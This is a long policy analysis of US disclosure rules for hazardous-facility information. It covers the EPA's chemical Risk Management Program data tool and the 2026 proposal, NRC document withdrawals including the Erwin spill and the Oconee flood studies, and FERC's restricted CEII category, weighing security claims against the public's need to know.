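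The tool lasted about 13 months. In January 2025 a coalition of industry groups asked the EPA to shut it down immediately, arguing that it exposed sensitive security information. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Moves to Redo Chemical Disasters Safety Protections* lists the American Chemistry Council, the American Petroleum Institute and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce among the groups that pressed the agency that month to undo the 2024 rule. The EPA took the tool down on April 18, 2025, without public notice, according to the State Attorneys General's *Rulemaking Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026). Davis's *Hazardous Risk Reporting Resource at Risk of Trump Blackout* reported that volunteers from EDGI had been copying the data in case this happened.

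The EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, updated in July 2026, gives a different reason for the removal: the agency is evaluating and enhancing the tool to reflect changes to the program. In the meantime, the page directs people to the reading rooms, the address checker and FOIA requests. Chernila and Pacenza complain that the EPA then asked for comments on changes to a tool that commenters could no longer open.

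### The proposal of February 24, 2026

The EPA now proposes to bring back a reduced version of the tool and write it into the regulations. The agency itself would publish the information, and plants would no longer have to answer requests. For each facility, the tool would show:

- the names of its regulated chemicals
- a safety data sheet for each one
- its accident history
- emergency information: whether its own staff would respond to a release, how it would notify people, and the name and telephone number of the local emergency planning committee
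- its scheduled emergency exercises.

The proposal would keep the offsite consequence analyses in the reading rooms. The list also omits the quantity of each chemical on site. Users would lose the map and could search only by county or facility name. The proposal would also repeal the duties to advertise that information is available, to translate it and to explain why safety recommendations were declined.

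The plan would give the public more access than it has had since April 2025, but less than the tool offered in 2024. A later administration would also find it harder to withdraw this access without a new rulemaking. EPA's *Fact Sheet* describes the plan as "providing limited RMP information" to meet both emergency needs and security concerns.

The EPA says that anyone who wants more information can telephone the local committee named in the tool. This will not work in many places. A 2023 survey that the agency cites found 2,554 active committees and about 1,236, nearly a third of the total, that were inactive or whose status was unknown. The EPA suggests that the tool would at least show where committees are inactive. The attorneys general of 19 states and the District of Columbia, joined by a Texas county, object that residents may not know the EPA website exists. They want the EPA both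 to restore the original tool and to keep the plants' duties.

The agency also asked for views on two alternatives. It could run the reduced tool without writing it into the regulations, or take the tool offline permanently. It warned that the second option might leave emergency planners without critical information and might violate FOIA.

Public comment on the EPA's proposed revisions closed on May 11, 2026, and the agency was still reviewing the comments in July. In its August 7 note, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane said it expected a final rule later in the year. Until the agency issues one, the 2024 rule remains law, including its requirement that plants answer local requests starting in May 2027.

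### Evidence about attacks

The dispute in 2000 had relied on predictions, but by 2024 the EPA could cite some data. In a 2021 study, Matteo Iaiani and colleagues compiled a database of deliberate acts against chemical processing facilities and documented 84 incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. According to the EPA, the database contains no terrorist events in North America's process industries after the 1970s, excluding pipelines and transportation. In 2026 the agency said it was "not aware of any new data" linking the publication of sensitive RMP data to crime or deliberate releases. It still proposed, for security reasons, to remove the map and limit the search.

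In their Heritage Foundation comment, Bean and Kolodny reply that the study counts only attacks that took place, while most plots that the authorities stopped are secret and so never enter a public database. They note that the Justice Department's 2000 assessment mentioned two such plots, neither of which would appear in the study. They add that the screening program has found people with terrorist ties, which they say shows that terrorists are still interested in chemical sites.

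The objection is right that a record of completed attacks will understate how many people are trying if the police stop most plots. But foiled plots are relevant to disclosure only if the plotters used published hazard data, or would have, and the two former officials describe no such case. People who sought jobs or visits at a plant had already chosen their target. The comment's public examples are a 2021 ransomware attack that led Colonial Pipeline to halt its operations for six days, and Iranian hackers' defacement of controls at water plants in Pennsylvania. Neither attack released chemicals, and the comment does not connect either to data from an RMP.

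The absence of attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because such attacks would be rare in any case. If they occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). At a rate of about one attack every 13 years, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 40 years, so the record does not firmly rule out a rate that high.

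The record is also a weak test of the effect of disclosure. The government never put the full OCAs online, so the release of the data that most worried officials in 2000 remains untested. The other parts of the plans were on the EPA's site from 1999 to 2001 and again from 2024 to 2025, and on private sites for years in between. No attack followed, which is mildly reassuring about those parts, but an increase in a very small risk could easily have gone unnoticed.

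The evidence that disclosure helps people prepare is indirect too. The EPA cites a 2020 review by Holly Carter, John Drury and Richard Amlôt of public information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, and a 2025 update to it. The update found that any education before an incident improved people's knowledge and intention to act, and that more intensive training improved both more. But a database entry with a chemical's name and a list of past accidents is not training, and residents would have to find it first. The agency's own assessment in 2000 of disclosure and accidents provides better support, with the limits already described.

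### The aggregation problem

Bean and Kolodny mainly argue that the proposed tool would create the same aggregation problem that officials had raised about the OCAs in 2000. An attacker would want a plant with a very dangerous chemical, many neighbors, a record of accidents and a weak emergency response. Under the 2024 rule's system of requests, they argue, the attacker would have to go through thousands of separate disclosures to compare plants on these points, which would take time and might attract attention. A central database would remove both obstacles. They add that automated data collection and large language models have made it much easier to extract a target list from a public database than it was in 2000.

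Some of this is persuasive. The proposed tool would include accident histories and show which plants rely on outside responders. Limiting searches to one county at a time would be a weak defense, because the country has only a little over 3,000 counties and a simple program could query them all.

But the comment overstates what the tool would contain. It describes a database that returns each plant's OCA, and it refers to "population exposure data", but the EPA's proposal excludes both. Users would not learn how far a release could travel or how many people it could reach. They could use maps and census data to estimate how many people live nearby, but they would know only that a plant held more than the regulatory threshold of a chemical, not how much more.

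The comparison with the 2024 rule is also incomplete, because that rule came with a central tool that was easier to search than the one now proposed. The new version would therefore reduce aggregation compared with 2024. The point about automation applies to scattered data as well. If software can easily collect facts from thousands of company websites, keeping them apart protects them less than it did in 2000. Private archives already hold copies of the EPA's data, and the agency cannot restrict searches of those copies, though they will become less useful to everyone as they age.

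The two former officials make several further objections:

- **Federal custody.** Chinese hackers have penetrated US telecommunications networks, and foreign spies recruit government insiders, so the EPA may be unable to protect its data. This is a concern about the restricted database, which the agency has to keep whether or not it publishes the rest. Nobody needs to steal what is on a public website.
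- **Worse reporting.** Firms that expect publication may file vaguer or less accurate plans, leaving regulators and responders worse off. The incentive is plausible, but the comment offers no evidence that firms have acted on it.
- **FOIA.** The duty to post records applies only after three requests, so about 36,000 requests would be necessary to cover 12,000 plants. That assumes one request per plant. A requester can ask for the whole database at once, as OMB Watch in effect did.
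- **The purpose of the law.** Congress, they say, told firms to send their plans to the EPA and said nothing about the public. This is wrong, because the same section of the Clean Air Act makes the plans available to the public.

EDGI answers the security case by arguing that if a release would be catastrophic enough to attract terrorists, it is serious enough for neighbors to know about. Defenders of secrecy can accept that the danger is serious and still argue that publication would increase it. EDGI's argument is more effective against another part of the 2026 proposal, which would repeal requirements for existing refineries and chemical plants to assess safer technology. The EPA cannot easily cite the threat of attack to justify withholding information while relaxing rules that might reduce the damage from an attack.

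### Costs and accident counts

The EPA estimates that the information requirements of the 2024 rule would cost industry $12.8 million a year. Chernila and Pacenza divide this by the 11,510 facilities registered in 2023 and get $1,112 per facility, which they call negligible for companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

Bean and Kolodny correctly emphasize that the information requirements, at $127 million over ten years, are the most expensive part of the 2024 rule after the safer-technology requirements, and that some chemical facilities have five or fewer employees. Costs also vary widely around the average, particularly for translation, which the EPA had earlier estimated at $1,400 to $15,000 per facility. Still, changes to the information requirements account for only about 5% of the gross savings in the 2026 proposal. Roughly two-thirds comes from no longer requiring some plants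 to adopt safer technology.

The two sides also use different counts of accidents. The EPA notes that reportable accidents at facilities in the program fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, and concludes that many plants already had successful prevention programs. The number of facilities also fell, from 12,396 to 11,510, so the accident rate fell 41%, from about 11.9 to 7.0 per thousand facilities.

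Chernila and Pacenza respond by citing a tracker run by the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters, which recorded 213 dangerous incidents in 2025 and 105 in the first five months of 2026. Only 66 of the 2025 incidents and 26 of the 2026 incidents were at facilities in the EPA's program. The advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) found that accidental releases reported to the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025. Releases involving injuries or deaths rose from 60 to 89.

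These figures don't contradict the EPA's. The trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry explains that the board's reporting rule and the EPA's program cover overlapping but different facilities and events, and that the board's data do not show how many releases happened at plants in the program. The rise came before the EPA proposed its changes, so the proposal cannot have caused it. Earthjustice's *Health and Safety Protections Against Chemical Emergencies Eliminated and Weakened* counts 113 deaths and more than 20,000 people injured or seeking treatment since 2004. These totals measure the harm from accidents, and the EPA does not deny that accidents remain a problem.

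None of the counts isolates the effect of disclosure. Accidents in the EPA's program fell during a decade when the agency kept the plans off its website, so the decline did not require official online publication, though publication might have reduced accidents further. The data tool was online too briefly to show whether it made plants safer, and the EPA's figures stop in 2023, the year before the tool opened.

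## Nuclear plants: safeguards information and withdrawn documents

In 1980, Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and nuclear fuel plants, to keep security details secret. The disputes since 2001 concern other documents, which the NRC used to publish and then withheld in case they helped an attacker. These included emergency plans, inspection reports and studies of what could go wrong at a plant. In two cases, the withheld documents contained evidence of a safety problem.

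### Safeguards information

Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to protect what the law calls safeguards information. Under the text in the U.S. Code, this means a company's detailed arrangements for:

- guarding and keeping track of plutonium and enriched uranium
- guarding other radioactive material in significant quantities
- guarding equipment that is vital to a plant's safety, including where that equipment is.

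The details qualify only if their release could reasonably be expected to cause serious harm by "significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion, or sabotage". The NRC must also apply the minimum restrictions needed and justify each new rule to Congress. It may not withhold the information from congressional committees or use the Act to hide the routes and quantities of nuclear waste shipments. Courts can review its decisions to withhold information, as with other FOIA refusals.

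The NRC's detailed rule, which FindLaw reproduces, covers security plans, alarm layouts, patrol schedules, lock combinations, and the size and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack. It also covers security weaknesses that inspectors have found but the plant has not yet fixed. Once the plant fixes them, the NRC can consider releasing the findings.

Safeguards information is unclassified, so readers do not need a security clearance, but they must have a "need to know" and pass both an FBI criminal-record check and a background check for trustworthiness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) exempts some groups from fingerprinting, including members of Congress and police officers. In 2005 the agency proposed a second category, "Safeguards Information-Modified Handling", and Congress passed a new fingerprinting requirement, according to the agency's revised proposal (NRC,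 2006).

Anyone who breaks the rules on safeguards information faces civil fines, whether or not they work in the industry, and a willful violation is a crime under another section of the U.S. Code. The 1999 ban on releasing chemical data applied to far fewer people.

*NRC Initiates Additional Security Review of Publicly Available Documents* (2004) states that no classified or safeguards material "is now or has ever been permitted" on the NRC's website. This describes a policy and does not prove that no such material was ever posted. By the NRC's own account, then, the documents it withdrew in 2001 and 2004 were less sensitive ones that it had thought safe to publish. According to the NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information* (2009), the agency now treats some information that it once considered public as "sensitive unclassified information".

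### The website closure of October 2001

On October 4, 2001, NRC staff received a notice headed *Update on Web Site and ADAMS Review* (2001). It said the NRC was removing emergency plans for specific facilities, and reference works called Plant Information Books, from its website and from ADAMS, its online document library. The notice acknowledged that the public could still get paper or microfiche copies at many places around the country, but the NRC would no longer make them "conveniently available". Like the reading rooms for chemical data, the policy made the documents harder to get without making them secret.

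Six days later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the whole website. Its chairman, Nils Diaz, later explained in a letter to Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts that the agency had realized drawings and descriptions of nuclear facilities were online and could help a terrorist (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2004). Staff reviewed thousands of documents and removed more than 1,000.

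The consumer group Public Citizen's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Indiscriminately Denies Citizens Information* called the closure of the NRC's website an overreaction. Other agencies had removed only particular pages, such as the Department of Transportation's pipeline maps. The NRC had also cut off access to reactors' safety records and notices of public meetings, which had nothing to do with a plant's vulnerability to attack. Tyson Slocum, the group's research director, said the government should perhaps shut down the reactors, rather than the website, if they were such dangerous targets.

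An NRC spokesman told the group that no specific threat had prompted the closure and that he did not know how long it would last. Another spokesman told the *Chicago Tribune* that the agency was working with the White House and the Defense Department to remove sensitive pages, such as those giving a reactor's exact coordinates.

Closing the whole website was a defensible precaution while staff had thousands of documents to check, but the closure lasted a long time. In April 2002 staff were still proposing criteria for rebuilding the site. By then they had restored performance indicators, inspection findings and the locations of licensed facilities, because many people wanted them.

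The commissioners approved the criteria in May 2002, and a later NRC chairman, Dale Klein, attached them to a letter (Klein 2006). Staff would withhold information only if its release could give an adversary a "clear and significant benefit" in an attack. If they were unsure whether the benefits of release outweighed the risks, they would publish. Examples of what to withhold included exact wall thicknesses, which staff could replace with a phrase such as "several feet", and drawings showing the location of safety equipment.

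Markey had asked for a list of the withdrawn documents in November 2001. In March 2002 the NRC promised him a list of categories, which it finally sent in December 2004, with an apology for its "inadvertent failure" to do so earlier. The categories included:

- emergency plans for reactors
- risk notebooks for inspectors at each plant
- studies of how external events, such as earthquakes and floods, could damage a plant
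- data on the pools that hold spent fuel
- procedures for abnormal conditions.

The withdrawn documents included emergency plans, which are useful to people who live near a reactor. For three years, these people also had no official list of what else was missing. The 1999 chemical law had at least been negotiated in Congress and required public rulemaking, but the NRC withdrew these documents on its own authority.

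### The library suspension of October 2004

The 2001 review focused on power reactors and certain fuel plants. Under the 2002 criteria, staff were not to recheck documents that were still widely available online. As a result, the library still held sensitive papers about research reactors and other users of radioactive material, and journalists found some in October 2004. Nextgov's *NRC library goes off-line* cites a CNN report that these papers included floor plans of university nuclear laboratories and the types and locations of the materials there.

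NRC staff briefed the commissioners' offices on October 22, and on October 25 the agency suspended public access to the entire library of hundreds of thousands of documents. It also closed the electronic docket for licensing hearings and its collection on the proposed nuclear waste repository. Diaz explained that the NRC had no immediate way to remove only the suspect files. Markey had heard that at least one commissioner learned of the decision afterwards, and he asked how each had voted. Diaz replied that the Commission had decided after consulting the staff, but he did not say how each commissioner had voted.

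The NRC restored the collection in phases. It restored documents on the waste repository on November 3, according to *NRC Restores Various Documents Removed From Web Site for Security Review* (2004). Papers for other hearings were next, followed by the remaining reactor documents, and the agency expected documents on nuclear materials to take longest. In the meantime, people could call the NRC's Public Document Room and ask for documents they needed urgently, one at a time.

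Licensing proceedings continued, though Diaz accepted that some might need more time. He also told Markey that the industry had no special access to the library. A company still had an advantage over its opponents, because it already had the documents about its own plant and they did not.

Markey wrote that after September 11 the Commission had told its licensing boards to exclude arguments about terrorism because the threat was speculative, yet it now thought the threat serious enough to close the library. Diaz answered that the Commission had ruled only that environmental law did not require it to consider worst-case attacks, and that it had not directly compared the two threats.

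The suspension came with a wider test for withholding documents.

| Test | What the NRC withholds |
|---|---|
| Section 147 (1980) | Security details whose release could significantly increase the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage |
| Staff criteria (2002) | Information that could clearly and significantly benefit an attacker. In doubtful cases, staff publish |
| Chairman's statement (2004) | Anything that could be useful to a terrorist, or could reasonably be expected to be |

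An NRC spokesman, David McIntyre, went further and said the new standard covered anything that could "conceivably" be useful. Almost any fact about a building could conceivably help someone attack it. The 2002 criteria had required staff to consider how much a document would help an attacker and what the public would lose without it, but the new wording left out both factors.

The NRC also began withholding whole classes of documents. *NRC Restores Public Access to Information* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes one such policy, which started in late 2004 and covered everything plant owners sent the agency about fire protection and emergency planning. David Lochbaum, a nuclear specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, writes that his organization learned of the policy only in July 2014. The group and four others asked the NRC to end it, and in June 2015 the commissioners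 voted unanimously to withhold only the sensitive documents.

Lochbaum accepts that the policy had a reason in 2004, when there was no agreed definition of "sensitive" and plant owners had no procedure for marking such material. Both problems were solved long before 2015, but the policy had no expiry date, and outsiders could hardly press for its repeal without knowing about it.

### The uranium spill at Erwin

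Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company in Erwin, Tennessee, makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors and also converts weapons-grade uranium into fuel for commercial ones. In early March 2006, workers there drained some filters to move a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous material, and failed to close the system tightly. On March 6, during the next transfer, about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked into the glovebox and onto the floor. Workers had reported yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times before, but their supervisors had assumed it was harmless natural uranium left from a test.

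If enough enriched uranium collects in a compact space, it can start a self-sustaining chain reaction, called a criticality, that gives off intense radiation. The glovebox and a nearby elevator pit were both shaped in a way that made this possible. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* (2007) concluded that the full volume of the transfer would have been more than enough for a criticality. None occurred, but one would probably have given at least one worker a dose high enough to cause acute illness or death.

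The NRC investigated the spill. Its resident inspector talked to the mayor of Erwin in the weeks afterward, and Tennessee's radiation agency received the inspection report in June 2006, according to Klein (2007), a letter to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The public and Congress did not learn of the spill for 13 months, even though it closed the plant for seven months, according to Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007), which cites a *New York Times* story.

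The reason was a policy from August 2004. That spring the Energy Department's Office of Naval Reactors had complained about NRC documents on Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies, a Virginia company that did similar work. Barton (2007), a letter from Republican congressmen Joe Barton and Ed Whitfield, describes the concern as a version of the aggregation problem, in which the documents could weaken security at Erwin "when accumulated". The NRC removed 1,740 documents from its public archive and marked all future correspondence about the companies' Navy work "official use only". It gave the policy the same marking, so outsiders could not read it either.

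Klein defended the original decision. Most commercial fuel plants handle low-enriched uranium, but these two held highly enriched uranium, which poses a greater security risk. Naval Reactors had also given specific examples of how published information could be dangerous. The spill, however, happened on the commercial side of the plant. CBS News' *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public* reports that McIntyre told the Associated Press it could be hard to separate the company's secret work from its public work.

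The spill became public because another law requires the NRC to send Congress an annual report on significant safety events. The commissioners voted to set aside the secrecy policy and name the company in that report, which came out in April 2007. The Associated Press reported on the policy the next month.

By then the public had also missed a chance to request a hearing. On February 21, 2007, the NRC had ordered the company to review and improve its safety culture, but did not fine it, although the agency put the spill in its second most serious class of violation. People affected by the order had 20 days to request a hearing. The order was itself "official use only", so the deadline passed in mid-March without the public knowing about the order or the spill. Klein admitted that the NRC had not explicitly considered hearing rights when it adopted the policy. The House Committee on Energy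 and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007) counted 45 license amendments that the policy had covered.

Democratic and Republican leaders of the committee objected, as did NRC commissioner Edward McGaffigan. He said at a closed meeting in May that keeping information from terrorists was "entirely separate" from dealing with an event that could have killed a worker. The NRC's executive director, Luis Reyes, agreed that "the pendulum maybe swung too far".

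In July the NRC published the February order in full and reopened the period for requesting a hearing. Its *Notice of Publication of Confirmatory Order and Opportunity for Hearing* (2007) explained that the order "does not identify current security issues". On August 31 the commissioners overturned the 2004 policy. About 1,900 documents written since January 2004 were still unavailable, according to the NRC's *NRC to Release Documents Regarding Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies* (2007). Staff would release the important ones, including inspection reports and enforcement actions, and black out only the sensitive parts. They would treat future documents the same way. In that announcement, the NRC made no promise about older papers among the 1,740 it had removed from its archive.

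In September the agency held its first public meeting about the plant since April 2004, according to the NRC's *NRC Schedules Two Meetings to Discuss NFS Nuclear Fuel Plant Performance* (2007).

The NRC dealt with the hazard despite the secrecy. Its inspectors looked for root causes and carried out three reviews before letting that part of the plant restart, and the company filled the elevator pit with concrete. But residents could not judge whether the response was adequate or question the decision not to impose a fine. A company executive, Timothy Lindstrom, said it would have been better to have the discussion 18 months earlier.

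### Access to protected documents in hearings

When the NRC published the Erwin order, residents regained the right to request a hearing. Five individuals and the Sierra Club did so, and the NRC set up a board of judges to consider their requests (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2007). NRC staff urged the board to reject the Sierra Club's request. *Memorandum and Order Dated December 13, 2007, Denying Requests for Hearing* (Vietti-Cook, 2008) reports that the board denied all six requests in December 2007 and that the commissioners declined to review the decision.

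Participants in a licensing case can ask to see protected documents, and the procedure depends on the type of document. To see safeguards information, a participant or outside expert must pass the usual checks and show a need to know. NRC staff make the first decision on need if they hold a copy of the document. Otherwise the organization that produced it decides, so a participant may have to persuade the company whose license they are challenging. If the participant disagrees with the decision, the hearing's presiding officer resolves the dispute.

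For other sensitive documents, the participant applies to NRC staff. A timetable published with the NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2009) gives staff until day 20 to decide whether the participant is likely to have standing, meaning a legal stake in the outcome, and whether they need the information. Participants have to explain why they need a document they have not read, which is easier for an experienced lawyer or engineer than for a neighbor of the plant.

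This form of tiered access lets experts test a company's claims without putting sensitive details online. But it works only for people who know that a case exists and have a legal stake in it. It did not help residents of Erwin before the order became public, or people who wanted information about a hazard when no license was at issue.

### Dam failure and the Oconee plant

The Oconee nuclear station in South Carolina has three reactors and stands about 11 miles downstream of the Jocassee Dam. If the dam failed, the flood could disable the systems that cool the reactors, as the tsunami did at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011.

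Officials had been discussing this danger for years. In August 2008 the NRC wrote to the plant's owner, Duke Energy, about flooding and then met privately with the company. A list of flood documents that the NRC has since released also includes slides for a Homeland Security briefing and the agenda for a call with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates hydroelectric dams.

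NRC staff disagreed about the risk. When the agency prepared to accept Duke's flood analysis, one employee filed a formal dissent, now public as the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process*. The draft letter treated Duke's assumptions as covering the worst flood a dam failure could cause, but the employee objected that the assumed reservoir levels did not. The NRC marked the dissent "official use only".

In July 2011 NRC staff finished a wider report on dam failures. It found that 34 reactors, a third of the country's total, could face larger floods than they were designed to withstand, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2012). The NRC released the report in response to a FOIA request, but removed large portions, citing security.

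In September 2012 the report's lead author, Richard Perkins, wrote to the NRC's inspector general that the agency had "intentionally mischaracterized" safety information as security information to hide it from the public. Truthout reported that he described the missing material as general. HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims* reported that a second NRC risk engineer had raised similar concerns, particularly about Oconee.

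Another NRC engineer, Lawrence Criscione, wrote to the agency's chair about Oconee four days after Perkins's letter. He also sent congressional staff an email titled *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station*. In October *HuffPost* published details from a leaked copy of the full report.

Duke replied that the plant was safe and that it was still considering further flood protection as part of the industry's response to Fukushima. Criscione told HuffPost that the company's assurance about flooding was double-speak, because the regulations did not require a plant to be able to survive a flood caused by the failure of the Jocassee Dam.

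The advocacy group PEER used FOIA to obtain Criscione's letter and an NRC document stating that concerns about dam failure were unlikely to have "stood out" from the licensing papers alone. An outside expert who had read only the plant's public license would probably have missed the problem. In February 2013, Criscione filed his own FOIA request for the NRC's plan for communicating about the flood risk, and he appealed the agency's response (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2013).

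Criscione also took his complaint to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures, and it asked the NRC to investigate. The Office of Special Counsel's *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants Persist* (2017) reported that the investigation had found that 19 nuclear power stations failed to protect against flooding.

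At Oconee, the NRC had meanwhile lowered its estimate of how high a flood barrier needed to be. Criscione strongly disagreed and still considered the plant unsafe. In its letter to the president, the Office of Special Counsel (2017) noted that he also objected to the NRC's decision not to interview four employees he had suggested. The office asked the NRC for more information about the barrier and existing protective measures.

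The finding about 19 stations supports the engineers' view that flooding was a serious and widespread safety problem. It doesn't show that officials censored the report in bad faith, or that plants would have acted sooner if the NRC had published it in full. Secrecy was still potentially more harmful at Oconee than at Erwin, where the NRC had recognized the danger and acted on it. At Oconee, the NRC's own engineers disagreed about how large the flood could be, and independent experts could have checked the assumptions.

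There was also a real security argument for withholding a report that explains how a broken dam could disable a nuclear plant, because it points an attacker to a second target that may be less well guarded. But anyone with a map can see that the dam is upstream. Details such as the height and timing of the flood would be more useful to an attacker, but an engineer would also need them to judge whether a flood wall is tall enough.

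The NRC now shares some decisions of this kind with FERC. In 2024 FERC approved the redactions in an NRC transcript containing critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII), FERC's category of restricted data. According to a note on the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings*, NRC staff removed the units of measure as well as the numbers, to match similar documents that FERC had released.

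### Evidence of a security gain

The best evidence about the 2001 withdrawals comes from public libraries. Until 1999 the NRC paid for document collections in libraries near nuclear plants, and most of the libraries kept them when the funding ended. In 2006 Representative Bart Gordon of Tennessee pointed out that the NRC had never removed the documents it now considered sensitive from these 86 collections. Investigators from the agency's inspector general had visited 25 of them and obtained documents that the NRC had removed from its website. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Letter to Chairman, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Concerning Status of Documents* (2006), Gordon argued that the same information could not be both a security threat and of no consequence.

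Klein replied that the libraries now owned the collections and that retrieving them would cost more than it was worth. He added that only a small amount of the material was sensitive, and that it was of minimal use to an attacker because it was old and plants had since improved their security. In one case, an NRC employee took the collection from a library in Pottstown, Pennsylvania, near the Limerick plant. The agency promptly returned it because this violated its policy.

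His answer is reasonable for the libraries, but it weakens the case for removing the same documents from the internet. If the paper copies were of little use to an attacker, removing the online copies at most made the documents slower to find and harder to collect in bulk. An attacker who had already chosen a plant could visit the library nearest to it. The NRC had better reason to withhold newer documents, which described plants after the security improvements and were never in the libraries.

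Some evidence suggests that part of the secrecy about Erwin was justified, but the public cannot examine it. Naval Reactors gave its examples in a classified letter, which House committee staff with clearances read in July 2007. The Democrats and Republicans who criticized the policy accepted that the NRC should withhold the kind of sensitive information that had worried Naval Reactors, but they objected to its withholding everything else as well. The February 2007 order supports their objection, because NRC staff found nothing to redact when they finally reviewed it.

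The case for protecting safeguards information is stronger than the case for withholding emergency plans and flood studies. A guard's patrol schedule or an alarm layout would directly help an intruder and is of little use to neighbors. In emergency plans and flood studies, the facts that might help an attacker are often the ones that residents and independent engineers need.

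## Energy infrastructure: restricted data on grids, pipelines and dams

FERC oversees the interstate power grid, approves gas pipelines that cross state lines and licenses hydroelectric dams. Companies that need its permission submit maps, engineering drawings and safety studies. Until October 2001, anyone could read most of these files online or in FERC's public reference room. The agency then withdrew many of them and created the restricted category it now calls CEII. Unlike the NRC, it also set up a process for people to get copies of the restricted files if they had a reason to see them.

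### From removal to a request system

FERC began restricting public access to documents on October 11, 2001, a month after the attacks. According to *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003), the FERC order that made the system of restrictions permanent, staff first blocked access to every oversized sheet, because these usually held maps or diagrams. They then blocked whole types of documents about dams, gas pipelines and transmission lines. They removed tens of thousands of documents without checking each one, and anyone who wanted to see one had to request it under FOIA.

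FERC's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2002), the proposal for the permanent rules, reports 188 of those requests by mid-August 2002. FERC refused 138 of them in whole or in part. In seven cases, staff found nothing critical in the documents and released them. In 29 others, they arranged for the requester to get the documents from the company, or from FERC under a confidentiality agreement. Seven requesters withdrew for unknown reasons, and seven requests were still open.

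FERC concluded that FOIA was poorly suited to handling requests for this information. Under FOIA, an agency cannot consider why someone wants a record, generally has to give everyone what it gives one person, and cannot control what recipients do with it. An engineer who needed a grid model for work therefore had no better claim to it than anyone else. Order No. 630, issued in February 2003, added a separate process through which an official called the CEII Coordinator could give documents exempt from FOIA to people who showed a need for them and agreed to keep them confidential.

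The American Library Association doubted that the restrictions were necessary, citing an estimate that insiders carry out 70% of attacks on infrastructure. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press shared that doubt and called the danger from public records speculative. FERC answered that its job was to reduce risks without waiting for proof that an attack was likely. It pointed to press reports that the FBI had found "multiple casings of sites" by internet users whose connections ran through Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Pakistan. The users had looked at power, water, nuclear and gas facilities, among others.

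Those reports are better evidence of hostile interest than the government had offered for chemical plants in 2000, but they don't show who the users were or whether those users had read anything from FERC. FERC also gave too little weight to the benefits of openness. When the Reporters Committee said that journalists had used such data to expose dangerous pipelines, FERC replied that pipeline safety was the Department of Transportation's responsibility. That is true, but residents benefit from learning about a dangerous pipeline whichever agency regulates it.

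### What counts as CEII

The definition now in force appears in FERC's *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016). It covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about existing or proposed critical infrastructure, if the information meets all four of these conditions:

- It gives details about the production, transport or distribution of energy.
- It could be useful to a person planning an attack.
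- It is exempt from disclosure under FOIA.
- It does more than give the general location of the infrastructure.

FERC added the words "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design" in 2006, according to its summary of its orders. The original definition covered any information that met the four conditions. It also covered more infrastructure than FERC had first proposed. The proposal used the USA PATRIOT Act's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers only systems so vital that losing them would be "debilitating". The final rule covered anything whose loss would "negatively affect" security, the economy or public health. FERC reasoned that destroying even a small facility could cause serious damage if it was part of a larger system.

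The location rule was the public's main protection, and most commenters opposed it. Pipeline and power companies wanted FERC to hide locations even when they were available elsewhere. They hoped other agencies would do the same and the public maps would go out of date. FERC checked the internet, found that the US Geological Survey was still selling detailed maps, and concluded that an attacker could find most energy facilities anyway.

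In practice, FERC treated a facility's location as public and details of how it worked as restricted. A map of a pipeline's route was public, but a diagram of the valves at a compressor station was CEII. For dams, the public could see the outline of a reservoir but not general design drawings or inundation information, which shows where the water would go if a dam failed. FERC later allowed companies to claim protection for locations that are not already known. Its example was a spare transformer in storage, since people can already see where a working transformer stands.

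At first FERC also kept many of the permitted maps off the internet, though anyone could get them from the reference room without giving a reason. FERC abolished this "non-Internet public" category in 2007.

FERC did not apply its reasoning about public sources consistently. In 2003 it was reluctant to withhold locations that people could find elsewhere. But in *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2005), FERC said it would keep protecting other sensitive information even if it was already public.

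### Requesting a document

Under the 2016 rule, a member of the public who wants a CEII document goes through these steps:

1. **Identification.** The requester sends the CEII Coordinator a signed request with their name, any other names they have used, their contact details and the name of any client. The Coordinator may also ask for their date and place of birth.
2. **Need.** The requester explains what they will use the document for, why they can't do the work without it, whether other information would do, and how long they need it.
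3. **Confidentiality.** The requester signs a non-disclosure agreement. They may use the document only for the stated purpose and discuss it only with other authorized recipients. They must store it securely, report any leak, and return or destroy it if FERC asks. FERC may audit them.
4. **Decision.** The company that filed the document gets at least five business days to comment. The Coordinator then decides whether the document really is CEII and weighs the requester's need against its sensitivity.
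5. **Appeal.** A requester who is refused has 20 business days to appeal to FERC's general counsel, and can then go to federal court.

Landowners near a project and participants in a FERC case can skip most of this process. Landowners can get detailed route maps without signing an agreement. Participants can ask the company directly for a document, which it must provide within five business days unless someone objects.

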